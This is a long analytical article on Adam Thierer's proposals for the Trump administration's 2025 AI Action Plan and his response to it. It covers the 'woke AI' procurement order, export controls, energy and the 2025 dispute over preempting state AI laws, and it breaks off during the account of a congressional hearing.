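# Adam Thierer on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan

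## The AI Action Plan and what Thierer asked for in March 2025

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. The plan laid out how the Trump administration meant to keep the United States ahead of China and other rivals in artificial intelligence. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst in Washington, had sent the White House his proposals for the plan in March 2025, and he published his main response on the day it came out.

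Thierer is a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. According to his R Street biography, he has covered technology policy since 1991 and spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University before joining R Street in 2022. He is best known for the principle of permissionless innovation, which is also the title of his 2016 book. Under this principle, people should be free to build and sell new technology without asking for approval first, and government should deal with harms when they appear. R Street described this idea as the root of his whole policy vision in an earlier biography. He objects to precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology that hasn't yet hurt anyone until its makers show that it is safe.

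### How the plan came about

On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write a plan for sustaining America's "global AI dominance". He had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI three days earlier. The new order also required the same advisers to identify agency actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

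The White House then asked the public for advice. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited anyone to send up to 15 pages by 15 March, on any subject from chips and energy to export controls. More than 10,000 comments came in, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025). Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan analysed them in *AI in every home*, published by the IAPP, a professional association of privacy specialists. They found that about 755 came from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organized groups, and the vast majority from private individuals.

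Everyone who submitted a comment had to include a statement letting the government reuse the text without attribution, as Thierer did. Because the government received thousands of comments and the finished plan credits none of them, a match between his requests and the plan is weak evidence that he influenced it. Several large companies had raised some of the same complaints.

Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote the plan, according to *Trump’s Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It contains more than 90 federal policy actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025). The actions fall under three pillars, which are listed in the government's summary, *America's AI Action Plan*. The first and longest, on innovation, includes cutting regulation, encouraging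 open models, retraining workers and getting federal agencies to use AI. The second, on infrastructure, covers data centers, the power grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, includes selling American AI to allies, tightening chip export controls and testing advanced models for national security risks.

Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of the plan. The Federal Register printed all three on 28 July.

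- With *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), he told agencies to speed up environmental reviews, offer federal land and arrange financial support for large data centers and the power equipment and chips behind them.
- With *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for selling complete packages abroad, from chips and cloud services to models and applications.
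- Under *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only those large language models whose developers follow two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

The orders bind federal agencies, within the limits of presidential power, while the plan only makes recommendations. IAPP describes it as an advisory document without the force of law. In the plain-text copy that forms AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), each heading has a short rationale followed by a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", many of which name a lead agency. Thierer most wanted to override state AI laws, but a recommendation cannot do that. It takes Congress or some existing federal authority.

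### The internet precedent

Thierer alone signed the March 2025 filing, which he wrote as the comments of the R Street Institute. He began his argument with the 1990s, when, he wrote, American policymakers made sure that the internet would escape the kind of regulation that had limited competition and choice in older communications industries. He wrote that they relied on flexible, market-oriented principles, and he cited the Clinton White House's Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. He also mentioned Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 and which shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped state and local governments from singling out electronic commerce for "multiple and discriminatory taxes".

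Thierer argued that the results justified the method. He cited Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2022, when the digital economy accounted for $2.6 trillion of value added, or 10 percent of American GDP, and 8.9 million jobs. American firms led in almost every part of the market. He wanted the United States to "replicate this winning policy formula" for AI.

Those numbers measure how big the sector became, but they can't separate the effect of light regulation from everything else that favoured American firms. To argue that regulation made the difference, Thierer relied on a comparison with Europe, which he thinks put itself out of contention by piling restrictive rules on digital entrepreneurs. The contrast is real, but Europe and the United States differ in much besides regulation. Thierer himself credited an influx of foreign talent, later in the filing, with helping America dominate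 the digital revolution. The precedent shows that light regulation was compatible with enormous growth, but it is harder to say how much of that growth it caused.

The question was urgent in March 2025 because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a powerful open model, R1, in January. Thierer took the release as proof that China was catching up quickly and that American policy could no longer treat AI mainly as a danger to avoid.

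### The guidance from Trump's first term

Thierer asked the administration to build on a 2020 memorandum when instructing federal agencies. Russell Vought wrote it as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking. The filing dates the memorandum to January 2020, but the January version was a draft, which the office released for comment in its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020). The office issued the final text on 17 November 2020.

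Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard" and to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. If a system lowered a risk that people already faced, the rules should presumably allow it. Before regulating, agencies were to ask whether they needed a new rule and to consider softer tools, such as guidance for a particular industry, pilot programs with exemptions from existing rules, and voluntary standards. Vought also noted that agencies could in some circumstances use their powers against inconsistent or burdensome state laws.

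Vought's memorandum still allowed narrow, evidence-based rules for specific and identifiable risks, and its ten principles for agencies included fairness, disclosure and safety. It covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialized tasks in one domain. Thierer called its test "a wise standard for AI regulatory oversight" in general. By 2025, though, much of the argument was about general-purpose models, and a standard that depends on what an AI system replaces is easier to apply to a program that reads X-rays than to a model that can write software, give medical advice and plan a cyberattack.

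### What agencies and Congress should do

Thierer's first request was that agencies enforce existing law before anyone writes new law for AI. He listed product recalls, the rules against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights statutes and common law suits. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race is breaking the law even if software made the decision. He argued that new rules based on the imagined harms of future products would treat innovators as "guilty until proven innocent".

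He also asked agencies to regulate what AI systems do rather than their inputs. The filing doesn't define inputs, but the term would naturally include training data, code and computing power. He wanted policy made sector by sector, so that regulators could break the problem into manageable pieces and respond to new risks as they emerged. He favored this approach because algorithms change quickly, and he thought standards negotiated among companies, experts and officials could keep up with them better than fixed rules.

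The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was already one source of such standards. The Biden administration had created an AI Safety Institute without authorization from Congress and then moved it into NIST; the Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Thierer asked the administration to work with Congress to keep NIST's approach voluntary and flexible, and to let Congress lead on AI safety and data privacy. He did not ask for the institute to be abolished.

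Thierer's most important request was for Congress to pass a national framework that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would raise costs and hit startups hardest. If Congress did not pass a framework, he proposed a "learning period moratorium", a temporary halt to new AI regulation at the federal, state and local levels. He cited two precedents, the 1998 internet tax law and a 2004 act that kept federal regulators from overregulating the early commercial human spaceflight industry. He admitted that it would be difficult to decide how far either measure should reach.

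All of this assumes that AI's harms are similar enough to familiar ones for existing law to cover them. Soon after Vought's guidance came out, the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, published a serious objection to that assumption. *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* addressed the guidance rather than the internet analogy, but its objection applies to both. Vought had written that many AI applications raise no novel issues. The Brookings commentary agreed but replied that many others do: AI can make discrimination systematic, enable large-scale corporate surveillance and shift power away from consumers and front-line employees. It can also make decisions harder to understand, which weakens the legal remedies of the people affected. Without updated rules and enforcement, the commentary argued, companies could use algorithms to skirt the law. It cited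 a federal housing rule which, in its view, made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that an algorithm had discriminated against them.

Thierer's best answer is his list of remedies that already apply to AI, which includes recall powers, consumer protection, civil rights law and the courts. He argued that using them as needed is more flexible than a new regime of advance controls. The list is a good response to the idea that no law governs AI, but it deals less well with the problem of proof, since a right to sue is worth little to someone who cannot find out how a decision was made. Thierer comes closest to addressing this in the filing when he suggests that Congress give agencies already working on AI more technical resources, if they need them.

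### Requests on particular subjects

The second half of the R Street Institute filing is more concrete and mentions DeepSeek often. Thierer asked the administration to protect open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that heavy regulation hurts open systems more than closed ones, and that if the United States restricted its own open systems, Chinese systems would take their place.

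Thierer drew a similar lesson about export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had greatly expanded controls on AI systems and related technologies, and Thierer wanted Trump to revise and limit them. DeepSeek had made its advances despite earlier restrictions. He accepted that some hardware controls would remain, but he thought the United States would stay ahead by out-competing China. The evidence only partly supports him. R1 showed that controls had not stopped Chinese progress, but they may still have slowed it.

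Thierer devoted two paragraphs to skilled immigration. Talented students and entrepreneurs from China had come to America to study and found companies, and he warned that the flow might be reversing as China trained and kept more of its own engineers. He asked the administration only to "carefully calibrate" immigration policy, and named no visa category or number. The AI Action Plan omitted the subject, as CSET noted.

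On energy the filing is much more specific, and here Thierer drew heavily on the work of R Street colleagues. They blamed the shortage of electricity for data centers largely on regulatory barriers and on utilities with government-backed monopolies. The filing therefore asks for three changes:

- Data-center developers should be able to choose a competitive power supplier and build next to a power plant, while the costs of grid infrastructure generally fall on whoever causes them.
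- Federal energy regulators should finish reforming the process for connecting new power plants to the grid, where getting an agreement typically takes five years.
- Government should simplify permits for all electric infrastructure and reduce the risk of litigation.

Thierer wanted every source of power that private investors would back, including renewables.

Thierer argued that training a model on copyrighted works should count as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, because a model learns ideas and does not reproduce particular expressions. He also argued that if developers had to license their training data, only the largest companies could afford it. This position put him at odds with most commenters, as IAPP found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individual commenters were worried about infringement in AI training. His argument depends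 mostly on his claim about what a model learns, and that claim is weakest where a model does reproduce passages from its training data.

His last request concerned free speech. AI systems handle information, so in his view government limits on them raise First Amendment questions. He also warned that domestic officials might "weaponize" algorithmic systems against particular groups or people, a worry that returned in July with the dispute over ideological bias. He asked lawmakers to leave Section 230 intact for existing online services and, ideally, to extend its protection to AI. Extending it would be a big step, because the 1996 law protects a website from liability for words that somebody else wrote, and a chatbot composes its own answers.

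## Thierer's verdict in July 2025: what he praised and what he questioned

Thierer's July 2025 analysis on the R Street Institute's website was titled *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, which fairly summarizes his verdict. He wrote that the plan "aligns closely" with the priorities in R Street's two filings, one by him and one on cybersecurity by his colleagues Haiman Wong and Brandon Pugh. He raised one objection, in half a sentence. He was more concerned about Congress. He wanted it to act on state AI laws because a later president could easily undo much of what Trump had done.

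### What he praised

Thierer centered his praise on the plan's call for a "try-first" culture for AI across American industry. He saw the phrase as an expression of permissionless innovation, which he credited with making American digital firms dominant worldwide. R Street had often argued in its work on AI that government should signal to entrepreneurs, investors and consumers that innovation is welcome, and he thought the plan sent that signal.

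The phrase "try-first" has a narrower meaning in context. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it closes a passage about large, established organizations, especially in health care, that have been slow to adopt AI tools. The administration blamed distrust, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. It proposed regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products quickly with help from a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration, and national standards for particular sectors. Thierer could accept both, since Vought's 2020 guidance had recommended pilot programs and voluntary standards. But the passage is mostly about getting cautious organizations to use existing tools, whereas permissionless innovation is about who needs approval.

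Thierer also listed several recommendations as notable, without discussing them individually. On open-source AI, the administration left the decision to release a model to its developer. It also proposed spot and forward markets for computing power, so that startups and academics would not need long contracts with the biggest cloud companies. It wanted employers to be able to reimburse AI courses tax-free, and it proposed a cybersecurity center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats. It also wanted to exempt more data-center projects from detailed environmental review, and to provide a frontier language model to every federal employee whose work could benefit from one.

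The last item on Thierer's list was government investment across the whole range of AI technology. Much of the list consists of programs that agencies would run and taxpayers would fund. Thierer did not ask what they would cost, although he is an analyst at a think tank that advocates limited government.

He concluded from the plan and the administration's earlier actions that beating China was the top priority and that the freedom to innovate and invest was the key to winning. He quoted David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto: "We've got to let the private sector cook." He also quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on "a strategy of both promotion and protection", but his own account is nearly all about promotion. Much of the plan's third pillar, on diplomacy and security, is about protection, but he discussed only its advice that American officials should use international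 bodies to argue for pro-innovation rules and against authoritarian influence.

### How closely the plan matched his requests

Thierer's claim of close alignment is easy to test against his March 2025 filing, which he summarized in the paragraph before the claim. He mentioned energy, copyright, algorithmic free speech, talent and a national framework, but left out export controls. The table below compares his main requests with the plan's text.

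| Request in March 2025 | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect open-source AI | Support for open models, with release up to the developer | Met |
| Point agencies toward light regulation | A search for federal rules to revise or repeal | Met |
| Keep NIST's approach voluntary | Guidelines, and testing in partnership with developers | Met |
| Enforce existing law before writing new law | No general AI regulation, but a review of past consumer-protection cases | Partly met |
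| Override state AI laws | Limits on funding for some states, but no call for a preemption law | Partly met |
| Open up energy markets | Faster permits, but priority for certain power sources | Partly met |
| Protect free speech | A commitment to free speech, with an ideological test for federal purchases | Partly met |
| Treat AI training as fair use | Nothing | Silent |
| Adjust immigration policy to attract talent | Nothing | Silent |
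| Revise and limit export controls | Stronger enforcement and new controls | Contrary |

Neither the 15 headings under the first pillar of *America's AI Action Plan* nor the recommendations address copyright or immigration. Thierer did not need a new White House policy on copyright, because he thought existing law was flexible enough and wanted disputes decided case by case. Immigration was a bigger omission, because he had been concerned about foreign talent, while the administration proposed to train Americans and to recruit leading AI researchers into federal agencies.

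On export controls, the administration went against Thierer's advice. It wanted to explore using location features on advanced chips to check that they had not reached "countries of concern", and to have the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials on enforcement worldwide. It also recommended new controls on components of chipmaking machines, and secondary tariffs as one way to make allies adopt similar controls. The plan clearly favored tighter controls, although the law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* that it gave no details of forthcoming controls on AI chips or equipment.

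The administration's plan to promote exports of American AI fits Thierer's preference for out-competing China, but it proposed wider export controls when he had asked for narrower ones. His colleague Mark Dalton argued for loosening them. R Street Institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits* quotes Dalton as saying that keeping the most advanced chips from Chinese companies would give them "an imperative" to create their own. Thierer did not take up this argument in his analysis.

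Energy is the most mixed case, and the plan comes closer to steering the market than to opening it. Thierer had asked for choice of power supplier and for competition among all sources, including renewables. The plan does not address choice of supplier. The administration recommended faster permits, but it gave priority on the grid to "dispatchable" sources, meaning plants that operators can turn up or down on demand, and to new kinds of geothermal and nuclear power. Wind and solar do not normally count as dispatchable. The administration also wanted to prevent the "premature" closure of existing plants, which S&P Global connected with the administration's earlier efforts to keep coal and other plants running.

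Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* that the permitting order also favors fossil fuels. They said its definitions implicitly exclude wind and solar, so a data center running on either would not get the faster treatment given to one running on fossil fuels.

An October 2025 filing by the R Street Institute suggests that much of this remained unsettled. The administration had asked which federal rules were holding AI back, as the plan recommended, and the institute repeated the three energy requests Thierer had made in March. It noted that more than 2,600 gigawatts of proposed generating capacity were waiting for a grid connection, over twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. It also asked again for fair use and simpler export controls. The filing shows the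 institute's position rather than Thierer's, but he had asked for most of the same things.

Thierer's July 2025 analysis does not name any of the three executive orders that Trump signed that day. He promised more R Street work on energy, cybersecurity and speech, so his silence about the permitting and export orders is not evidence that he approved of them. The permitting order offers loan guarantees and other federal support to large data centers, which is hard to reconcile with his call in March for "stronger markets, not panicked interventions".

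"Aligns closely" is therefore a fair description of the plan's approach to regulation but a generous one of its contents. The July 2025 analysis does not mention that the plan omitted two of the subjects Thierer had just listed, or that it called for more export controls when he had asked for fewer.

### The objection to "woke AI" rules

Thierer wrote that the plan had "some unnecessary regulatory elements". His one example was the provision that agencies should contract only with developers whose language models are "free from top-down ideological bias". He did not explain the objection there or name any other elements, although the plan has other rules he might have meant. One would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the plan would enforce this rule instead of relying on promises.

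Trump made the bias provision binding on agencies the same day, with the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Sacks designed it with Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). In the text that the White House published, Trump accepted that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. The order instead controls what agencies buy, through the two Unbiased AI Principles:

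- **Truth-seeking:** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", or diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

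As an example of the problem, Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

The Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to issue guidance. After that, agencies had to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a vendor broke the terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of shutting the system down. The guidance could make exceptions for national security systems.

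The order is milder than its title suggests. A vendor can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A company whose model leaned strongly to one side could arguably comply by disclosing that lean. Sacks was less even-handed when he described the target to reporters, saying "DEI is the main one."

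Thierer set out his objection more fully in a critique he wrote with Spence Purnell for the R Street Institute. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* quotes the critique and attributes it to both of them.

They agreed that neutrality was a worthy goal but doubted that officials could turn it into an enforceable rule. They wrote that nobody had formally defined "top-down" or "bias", so this and later administrations could interpret the words as they saw fit, and each party could target a different kind of speech. They also found a mistake in the plan, which recommends deleting references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's AI risk management framework even though the terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in it.

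Their complaint about definitions applies more to the plan than to the order. "Top-down" is the plan's phrase, while the order sets out the two principles and lists what it counts as DEI, including critical race theory and unconscious bias. But the list clarifies little, because DEI is only one example of a forbidden dogma and vendors must guess at the others.

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) described a case that shows how broadly such tests can be interpreted. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, accused Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta of bias because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among the past five presidents on antisemitism, which he treated as a departure from objective fact. Bailey was not acting under the order, but a federal official who shared his idea of objectivity could apply it to a contract.

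Purnell and Thierer also expected the order to cost developers money, because vendors would have to work through "a new minefield of speech-related concerns", although they thought the order's built-in flexibility might help. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, had similar doubts. It praised many parts of the plan but called the order's language ambiguous (Axios, *What we're hearing on the AI action plan*, 2025). Brookings argued, as Thierer does about state AI laws, that the burden would fall hardest on small developers, since large companies can absorb the legal risk.

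Purnell and Thierer warned that the order could set a dangerous precedent. They thought the market was unlikely to change and a First Amendment conflict was unlikely, since neither the plan nor the order directly regulates how companies make or use models. But if government could decide what counts as ideological bias, even for its own contracts, it would be involving itself in private platforms' decisions about speech, which the administration said government should not do. They considered state laws such as Colorado's a more serious problem, because those would bind private developers directly, and thought the order could distract from those laws.

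### Whether the government is only choosing what it buys

The main defense of the order is that the government, like any customer, may decide what to buy. A writer who had helped Sacks define "woke AI" made this case in City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute. The writer argued that every AI company builds values into its models, and that companies remain free to choose theirs while the government declines to pay for some of them. In a Lawfare article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein also wrote that the order was "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable, if imperfectly worded.

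The City Journal writer also predicted, approvingly, that federal contracting requirements would "profoundly influence" the future of AI, because the government is often the largest customer of big technology firms. If that prediction is right, Purnell and Thierer were too relaxed about the order's effect on the market, and it is harder to argue that the government is merely choosing its own tools.

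The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, accepted that the First Amendment lets the government choose to buy only services that reflect its own views. But it argued that the government may not use that power to influence what services and information the public can get. Lucrative contracts can push companies to add features or biases they would not otherwise choose, and these often reach ordinary users. EFF also argued that the order would make models less accurate by discouraging work on racial and gender bias. It gave the example of AI-generated pictures of judges, more than 90 percent of which showed men, although 34 percent of real judges are women.

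The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expected the same spillover. It thought a student asking ChatGPT about climate change would probably get answers similar to an Environmental Protection Agency employee's. But it also noted that the order left companies some leeway, and thought they might advertise their models as neutral without changing them much.

The procurement defense is therefore fairly strong if developers build a separate version for the government. But if they sell everyone the same version, a contract term written for federal employees affects everyone who uses the model. Purnell and Thierer offered no evidence for expecting little change, and their calm is surprising given Thierer's warning in March that officials might "weaponize" such systems.

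### Deregulation and the enforcement of existing law

Besides the order, Public Citizen criticized the deregulation that Thierer most admired. Branch and colleagues argued that the plan put industry's interests ahead of public protection when people were already using AI for voice-cloning scams and election disinformation. They thought regulatory sandboxes without public disclosure, harm mitigation or civil liability might work more as exemptions than as safeguards. They also objected to the plan's recommendations for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

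The administration wanted to review every FTC investigation begun under Biden to make sure none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted to review the agency's past orders and settlements, and to try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Branch and colleagues thought this could erode the FTC's ability to protect consumers just as AI was spreading through advertising, finance and online commerce.

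Thierer's general answer to such critics, given in his March 2025 filing for the R Street Institute, is that existing remedies make a "new regulatory superstructure" for AI unnecessary. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks deregulation leaves AI outside the law. It is much less convincing about the FTC, because the law on unfair and deceptive practices is one of the remedies he named, and dealing with harms after they appear requires an agency willing to bring cases.

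Thierer could reply that the FTC under Biden had stretched the law, and that civil rights statutes, product recalls and private lawsuits would remain. But the plan's test is whether a case unduly burdens innovation, and an administration that wants companies to move fast might see an undue burden in an ordinary case against a deceptive AI product. In July, Thierer did not mention the plan's review of FTC cases.

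Thierer and his critics agreed that the plan might not last. Branch and colleagues warned that a future administration could reverse course and leave companies with years of litigation and inconsistent rules, and argued that industry needs regular, predictable regulation. Thierer instead wanted Congress to protect the light-touch approach by law.

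## State AI laws and the call for Congress to act, July to December 2025

The White House could use the AI Action Plan to threaten to withhold money from states that passed AI laws, but not to cancel those laws. According to the text on AGORA, the administration told the Office of Management and Budget to work with agencies that have AI-related discretionary funds, so that they would consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding money and limit awards if state rules might make the funding less effective. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* also quotes the administration's promise not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati noted, in an analysis quoted by CFO Dive, that the administration did not define "prudent" or "burdensome", or say which funds a state could lose.

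Thierer quoted the instruction with approval in his July 2025 analysis for the R Street Institute. He likened it to the moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress had just considered, which would also have used federal spending to discourage state rules. Opponents criticized the condition as the moratorium under a different name, according to Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025).

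Thierer did not think the condition was enough, because the administration had only "some power" to hold off state regulation and a successor could drop the policy. As in March, he wanted Congress to pass either a moratorium or a preemption law.

### The moratorium that failed

Thierer had argued for a pause on AI regulation in April 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, his comments to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In May, that committee put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget package that became the One Big Beautiful Bill. EFF objected that the ban would override existing state protections and keep states, which had been more responsive than Congress, from reacting to new problems. The House passed the bill with the ban in it.

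Opposition came from both parties. Attorneys general of 40 states and territories wrote to congressional leaders against the moratorium in May, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, and 17 Republican governors did so in June. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the opposition in the Senate. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, she said the moratorium could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Senator Ted Cruz briefly worked on a compromise with a shorter pause and more exemptions, which Thierer supported. The compromise failed, and at the start of July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

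The margin understates support for the idea, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed. But many Republicans objected to the principle, as the governors' letter shows.

### The case against a patchwork

On 25 July, two days after the plan came out, Thierer accused four Democratic-led states, California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, of reviving Biden's approach to AI. Writing in City Journal, he warned that they would "call the shots for the entire nation", including Republican states. AI developers sell the same product everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for every state. R Street reposted the article as *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*.

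Thierer and Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, later made this argument most fully in R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, which they signed in early 2026. They compared state AI laws with a California law, upheld by the Supreme Court in 2023, against selling pork from closely confined pigs. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and the rest differently, they argued, but a laboratory cannot afford to train a second model for one state, and even small changes in training can alter how a model behaves everywhere.

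This is a good argument against state rules on how companies train models. It is weaker against the frontier-model laws that California and New York passed in 2025. By Frazier and Thierer's own account, those laws mainly require disclosures, risk assessments and transparency. A company can publish a safety document for California without training a second model. Frazier had told Congress that the California bill was the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen, and that he would like to see its disclosures at the federal level.

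Views on state AI laws don't divide neatly by party either. In September Thierer quoted three Democratic governors who worried about conflicting state rules, including Kathy Hochul of New York. In December Hochul signed her state's frontier-model law and boasted that it set the "national standard".

### The scheme he proposed to Congress

Thierer testified on 18 September before the House Judiciary subcommittee that covers AI. In his written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he said Congress could try another moratorium or preempt particular kinds of state law. For the second option he recommended three steps:

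1. Congress should expressly preempt state rules on frontier models and the laboratories that build them. NIST and CAISI should oversee the safety and security of these models, and Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. Thierer argued that state officials lack the necessary technical expertise and access to classified intelligence.
2. Congress should stop states from regulating AI development through mandatory audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias. Any such advance rules should be federal, and existing civil rights law should apply.
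3. NIST and CAISI should run a standing working group on other disputes between federal and state policy. It could, for example, write common definitions for state child-safety rules.

The general idea was that Washington would govern how companies develop AI and the states would mostly govern how people use it. Thierer left the states these powers:

- enforcing general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, fraud and competition against harmful uses of AI
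- deciding how AI is used in policing, schools and elections
- running sandboxes for experiments in sectors they already regulate
- passing "right to compute" laws such as Montana's, which protect public access to computing power

He also accepted that Congress might need to pass new "light-touch" safety rules, including transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, as long as they passed a strict cost-benefit test. This went further than his March filing, where he stressed existing law and voluntary standards. He did not say whether developers would have to obey NIST and CAISI. When Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked how their new role might work, he mostly explained why they were better suited to it than the states.

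### Colorado as the test case

Thierer's main example of a bad state law was Colorado's, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The law covers "high-risk" AI systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and the businesses that use these systems must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the businesses must also carry out impact assessments.

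Polis signed the law but warned that it would "create a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to replace such state laws with a national approach. He later endorsed a moratorium. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the law, and it had not taken effect by the end of the year.

Thierer saw the governor's regrets and the delay as proof that the law was a mistake. But Colorado's lawmakers delayed their own law before anyone had to comply with it, which is how state experiments are supposed to work. The delay also meant that nobody could measure the law's effects in 2025.

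The law had not taken effect, so its critics and supporters had only forecasts to argue over. In a late 2025 article, *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer cited an "independent analysis" predicting more than 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output in the technology sector alone. A November article from R Street put the losses at 40,000 jobs and $7 billion by 2030, and credited the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that favors free enterprise. The two sets of figures are compatible if the larger one covers the whole state economy, but Frazier and Thierer gave no method or range of uncertainty.

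They also exaggerated the law's scope by writing that it would essentially add a "DEI oversight layer" to "all algorithmic systems". Its main duties apply only to high-risk systems.

Colorado's law also shows how hard it is to separate AI development from use. When the law requires a bank to assess a lending program it bought, it regulates the use of AI, which Thierer would generally leave to the states. But it also requires an impact assessment for algorithmic bias, and he would have Congress preempt such requirements.

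### How many state laws there are

The figure Thierer cited most often was the more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country. The total is sound, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) also puts the number of state bills in 2025 above 1,000, and Frazier and Thierer later counted over 1,200. But by September, many of the bills had probably passed or died and were no longer pending. Thierer's source that month was an article he and Frazier had published in May, and most legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer.

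Far fewer bills became law. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 180 enacted in 2025, while ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of about 100 measures in 38 states. Those counts are roughly 8 to 15 percent of a total of 1,200 bills. The share was similar in health care, where the consulting firm Manatt Health found that states had introduced more than 250 health-related AI bills through October and enacted 33.

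Neither total separates laws that regulate private AI companies from the rest. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, judged the vast majority of the 2025 bills harmless. Many set up committees to study AI or made people liable for distributing AI-generated child pornography. So probably only a few laws seriously constrain developers. Thierer's argument can still hold, since a single California law may affect every major laboratory, but then the count of 1,000 bills does little to support it.

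His other figures need similar qualifications:

- He wrote in July that four states accounted for more than 240 bills, roughly a quarter of the total. The arithmetic is right, but California, New York, Illinois and Colorado also have nearly a quarter of the country's people.
- The 57 definitions of AI or automated decision systems came from a 2024 survey of state proposals. They show how differently legislators draft bills, but companies did not have to comply with 57 definitions.
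- He told the subcommittee that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American and only two European. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* mistakenly calls them AI companies. Like his comparison with Europe in March, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of regulation.

### The reply from Richards and Raskin

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told the same subcommittee that broad preemption would be "reckless". He argued that AI is a cluster of changing technologies that Congress could hardly define with care, according to the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). He said people could be sure AI would cause harm without knowing what kind, so stopping states from adapting would be dangerous.

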